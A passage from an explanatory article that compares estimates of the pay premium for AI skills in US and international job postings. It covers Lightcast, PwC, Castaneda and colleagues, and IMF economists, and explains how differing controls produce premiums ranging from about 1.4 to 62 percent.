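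Part of the drop may come from leaving out groups with fewer than 30 postings on either side. NextChapter doesn't match postings by employer either, and acknowledges that some of the remaining gap may reflect larger employers. It does avoid the problem Crofoot described, because it excludes postings that mention AI without naming a skill. But its sample is far from typical, since the $133,000 for postings without AI is about twice the $64,000 that Lightcast's figures imply. Neither of NextChapter's percentages can therefore be used as a corrected version of Lightcast's 28 percent.

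## Other estimates from the same data in 2025 and 2026

Analysts who used Lightcast's postings in 2025 and 2026 estimated the premium for AI skills at between 1.4 and 62 percent. The estimates differ mostly because the analysts compared different jobs. The accounting firm PwC, which reported the largest figure, compares AI postings with all other postings in the same sector, so a retailer's data scientists are compared with its cashiers. Economists at the IMF, who reported the smallest, compare postings from the same employer for the same occupation.

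### PwC's 56 and 62 percent

PwC bases its annual AI Jobs Barometer partly on Lightcast's data. The 2025 edition, *The Fearless Future*, reported that workers with AI skills earn 56 percent more on average, up from 25 percent the year before. The pay data came from job advertisements, though PwC wrote that it had compared workers in a given occupation, such as logistics managers, "who differ only on whether they have AI skills".

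*The Fearless Future* draws on 841 million job advertisements from 24 countries, nearly half of them from the United States, according to its methodology appendix. PwC counted a job as an AI job if the advertisement mentioned any of 376 skills, which include machine learning and ChatGPT but also screen readers, interactive kiosks and remote sensing. Since the previous edition, Lightcast had lengthened its list of AI skills and changed how it removed duplicates and assigned postings to sectors. The rise in PwC's estimate from 25 to 56 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that employers doubled the premium they offer for AI skills.

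In *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), PwC put the premium at 61.9 percent, using more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories. It also changed the previous year's figure from 56 to 57 percent without explanation. The 61.9 percent figure is an average over 16 sectors. Among the eight that PwC shows, the premium ranges from 16 percent in government to 118 percent in consumer markets.

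PwC again claims to compare similar workers, this time two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. But according to its description of the method, it divides all the postings in a sector into AI and non-AI jobs and calculates the percentage difference in their average advertised pay. In professional services, that would mean comparing lawyers and consultants who have AI skills with receptionists as well as with other lawyers. PwC adds that the estimates don't control for education, experience or location. If it pools all the countries, some of the gap could also reflect higher pay in countries where AI postings are more common.

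The appendix for 2025 describes a comparison within occupations. But PwC charted that year's premium by sector too, and treats the two years' figures as comparable, so the 56 percent may come from the same kind of sector comparison.

PwC also calls AI postings "AI specialist jobs", which it defines as jobs that require advanced AI skills such as prompt engineering or machine learning. In practice, it counts any posting with at least one skill from Lightcast's AI list. PwC's US edition of *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* divides AI jobs into user jobs, which need AI literacy or applied skills, and developer jobs, which need at least one advanced skill. Developer jobs make up no more than 14.3 percent of AI postings in any of the eight sectors it shows, so most "AI specialist jobs" there are user jobs that require no advanced AI skill.

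PwC mentioned none of these limits in its press release of June 15, 2026, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills*, and wrote that the premium for "workers with AI skills" had "continued to surge higher".

### Controlling for education and experience

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) adjusts for more differences between jobs. Bone and Stephany had also worked on the British estimate of 23 percent. For the United States, the three researchers drew a random sample of ten million Lightcast postings from 2018 through 2025 and counted a posting as AI if it mentioned any of 279 skills. About 36 percent of the postings stated pay, and the share was almost the same for AI postings as for the rest. In the British data, AI postings stated pay less often than others, so that concern does not apply to the US sample. The pay models use about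 3.5 million postings, including 45,000 AI postings.

Castaneda and colleagues controlled for industry, state, time, and the education and experience employers asked for. The premium fluctuated until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then climbed steadily to "almost 30%" by the end of 2025.

The true figure is probably a little higher. The caption to their chart describes the premium as "approaching 0.3". If the chart uses the logarithm of salary, as the pay models in their appendix do, 0.3 means about 35 percent. The appendix models, each of which also includes one advertised benefit, such as parental leave, give coefficients of around 0.22 (about 25 percent) for postings through 2022 and 0.28 (about 32 percent) for later ones.

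The pay models don't control for occupation or employer, so a software developer and an office manager count as comparable if they work in the same industry and state and need the same education and experience. Castaneda and colleagues did control for occupation in their models of which benefits employers advertise. They tried to control for employer there as well, but the models that included it failed to produce a solution. The British study had at least sorted jobs into nine broad occupations.

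In the appendix, AI skills carry a premium of about 34 percent among postings that don't offer remote work, but only 16 percent among those that do. Castaneda and colleagues think that workers may accept lower pay in return for working from home. But remote jobs are also more alike, since few are in shops, kitchens or warehouses, so looking only at them is a rough way of controlling for occupation. The lower premium among remote jobs therefore suggests that occupation matters.

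The mix of jobs could also explain why the premium grew more at small and medium-sized companies than at larger ones. Before late 2022, it was about 15 to 20 percent at companies of every size. It then rose to nearly 30 percent at small and medium-sized companies. Castaneda and colleagues concede that AI jobs may simply differ more from the other jobs at small companies than at large ones.

Both sets of US results are higher than expected given Lightcast's 28 percent. Controlling for education and experience should shrink the raw gap, but Castaneda and colleagues' adjusted premium is at least as large as Lightcast's raw one. The national gap should also normally be larger than most of the gaps within sectors, because AI postings are most common in well-paid sectors such as technology. But in PwC's US figures, the premium is above 28 percent in seven of the eight sectors, and ranges from 24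 percent in government to 150 percent in consumer markets.

The difference must come from how the figures were made. PwC's are averages for 2025, which a few very high salaries can pull up, while Lightcast's may be medians and cover earlier years. Whatever the reason, a more careful estimate could be higher than 28 percent.

### Comparing postings from the same employer

The IMF economists' study has the strictest controls. Koll and colleagues estimated the premium using the 53.4 million US postings from 2020 through 2024 that had stated pay and a known employer, industry, occupation and county.

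Koll and colleagues set out to measure the pay attached to new skills of every kind. They define a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the postings that mentioned it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in 2010 or 2011. That leaves 2,046 skills, which they had ChatGPT sort into AI-developer skills, AI-user skills and the rest, building on the list behind Stanford's AI Index. An AI skill that employers already requested regularly in 2010 therefore doesn't count as AI, and a posting that mentions only such skills falls into the comparison group.

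Their first design can be written like this:

log(pay) = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Other + employer-year + occupation-year + county-year + pay-period-year + number of skills + error

"AI" equals 1 if the posting lists at least one new AI skill and 0 otherwise. "Other" does the same for new non-AI skills. The next four terms are fixed effects for the employer, occupation, county and how pay is quoted (hourly or yearly, for example), with separate effects for each year. β₁ is the pay difference associated with new AI skills after accounting for the other terms.

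The model also holds constant the number of skills in the posting. In effect, it compares a posting that lists ten skills, one of them a new AI skill, with a posting that lists ten older skills.

Koll and colleagues estimate β₁ at 0.0737. Because the model uses the logarithm of pay, the exact premium is e^0.0737 − 1, or about 7.6 percent. The average posting in their sample offers $30.68 an hour, or about $64,000 for a full-time year, so the premium is roughly $4,900, compared with Lightcast's figure of almost $18,000.

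The second design keeps the employer control and adds a fixed effect for every combination of industry, occupation, county and year. It then compares an accountant's job in a Chicago hospital with other accountants' jobs in hospitals in the same county and year. About 7.5 million postings drop out because no other posting matches them that closely. The AI premium falls to 4.0 percent, or about $2,500 a year.

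The premium depends heavily on the kind of AI skill. AI-developer skills carry a premium of 9.2 percent in the first design and 5.9 percent in the second, which is stricter. The premiums for AI-user skills are 4.0 and 1.4 percent. In the stricter design, that is slightly less than the 1.6 percent premium for a new skill unrelated to AI. Generative AI tools were in wide use only during the last two years of the sample, so the premium for using them may have changed since.

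Even these estimates partly reflect differences between jobs. Unlike Castaneda and colleagues, Koll and colleagues don't control for required education or experience. If employers ask for AI skills more often in senior jobs, the true premium is even smaller. But Castaneda and colleagues cite a British study by Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues that found a similar premium, about 9 percent for AI and cybersecurity skills.

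### How much to control for

Strict controls can remove gains that workers care about, so the strictest estimate is not necessarily the best one. Suppose a payroll clerk who earns $50,000 learns machine learning and becomes a data analyst at a better-paying company for $80,000, a raise of 60 percent. Analysts at that company without AI skills earn $77,000. In a model that holds occupation and employer fixed, the estimated premium for the AI skill is only $3,000, or about 4 percent. If the skill got the clerk into that occupation and that company, the estimate omits most of the skill's value.

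Job postings can't show whether AI skills themselves account for the higher pay. An employer that asks for them may also want a statistics degree, and it may pay all its workers well. The 2020 study by Azar and colleagues found higher pay at AI-hiring firms even in postings without AI skills. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues find in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), an IMF discussion note, that young, innovative firms with easier access to finance drive much of the demand for new skills. Such firms could well pay more for reasons unrelated to those skills.

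Koll and colleagues estimate the premium with and without controlling for the employer, but only for new skills of all kinds together. With controls for industry, occupation and county, a new skill carries a premium of 6.5 percent. This falls to about 4.3 percent when they compare postings from the same employer, so about a third of the premium reflects differences between employers. Whether to count that third as a return to new skills depends on whether those skills help people get hired by higher-paying employers, which the regression does not test.

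Koll and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of skills on pay by looking at skills whose descriptions resemble those of breakthrough inventions patented between 2010 and 2016. They reason that nobody planned these inventions around the labor market, so the demand they created for new skills shouldn't depend on which employers paid well. This method gives a substantially larger premium than the ordinary regression. It also rests on a strong assumption, since postings that ask for skills close to a breakthrough may be for jobs that are more advanced in other ways too. The estimate again covers new skills in general, not AI skills alone.

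A course in machine learning might lead to a new occupation or employer, which is a reason not to control for those two. The same reasoning doesn't justify PwC's 62 percent, because a course can't give anyone ten years of experience or a doctorate, or move them to a richer country. Castaneda and colleagues' model comes closest to what this reasoning supports, because it controls for education and experience but not for occupation or employer. Their estimate of 30 to 35 percent still partly reflects the pay of people who got into well-paid occupations through some other ability.

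When an employer wants to add AI skills to an existing job, the company and occupation are already settled, so an estimate like Koll and colleagues' 4 to 8 percent is a more useful guide.

### From postings to earnings

It is harder to tell from job postings whether a student would earn more by learning an AI skill, because postings don't track workers. The best evidence would come from following the same people before and after they learned an AI skill, or from offering training to a random half of applicants and comparing their later pay with that of the other half. Either method would count a move to a better employer as a gain, but would not credit the course with the effect of a degree the student already had.

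Jaumotte and colleagues look beyond advertised pay by combining Lightcast's postings with the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. When the share of an area's postings that ask for a new skill rises by one percentage point, average pay there is 2.3 percent higher and employment is 1.3 percent higher. In Germany, they find a 0.9 percent gain in pay and no clear change in employment.

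These results are for whole areas, and the pay premium for the skills can't fully explain them. In the same note, a posting with a new skill offers at most 3.4 percent more than one without. If one extra job in a hundred paid 3.4 percent more, average pay would rise by only about 0.03 percent. Jaumotte and colleagues point to well-paid workers' spending on local services, which raises other people's pay. Places that are thriving for other reasons may also attract the employers that ask for new skills.

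Postings that ask for AI skills offer higher pay, but Jaumotte and colleagues find no overall gain in employment where demand for those skills grows. In occupations where AI can do many of the tasks and adds little to what people do, employment after five years is 3.6 percent lower in regions with more demand for AI skills than in other regions. Estimates of advertised pay do not account for the chance of being hired, which also matters to someone who trains for an AI job because of the premium.

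The table sets the estimates beside Lightcast's own.

| Source | Postings | What counts as AI | Controls | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast, 2025 | US, years not stated | Any of over 300 skills | None described | 28% |
| PwC, 2025 | 24 countries, pay in 2024 | Any of 376 skills | Occupation, according to PwC, though charted by sector | 56% |
| PwC, 2026 | 27 countries and territories, pay in 2025 | Any skill on Lightcast's AI list | Sector only | 62% |
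| Castaneda and colleagues | US, 2018–2025, 3.5 million with pay | Any of 279 skills | Industry, education, experience, state, time | Almost 30% by late 2025, or about 35% if the chart is in logarithms |
| Koll and colleagues, first design | US, 2020–2024, 53.4 million with pay | Any new AI skill | Employer, occupation, county, year, number of skills | 7.6% (users 4.0%, developers 9.2%) |
| Koll and colleagues, second design | Same | Same | As above, but within the same industry, occupation and county | 4.0% (users 1.4%, developers 5.9%) |
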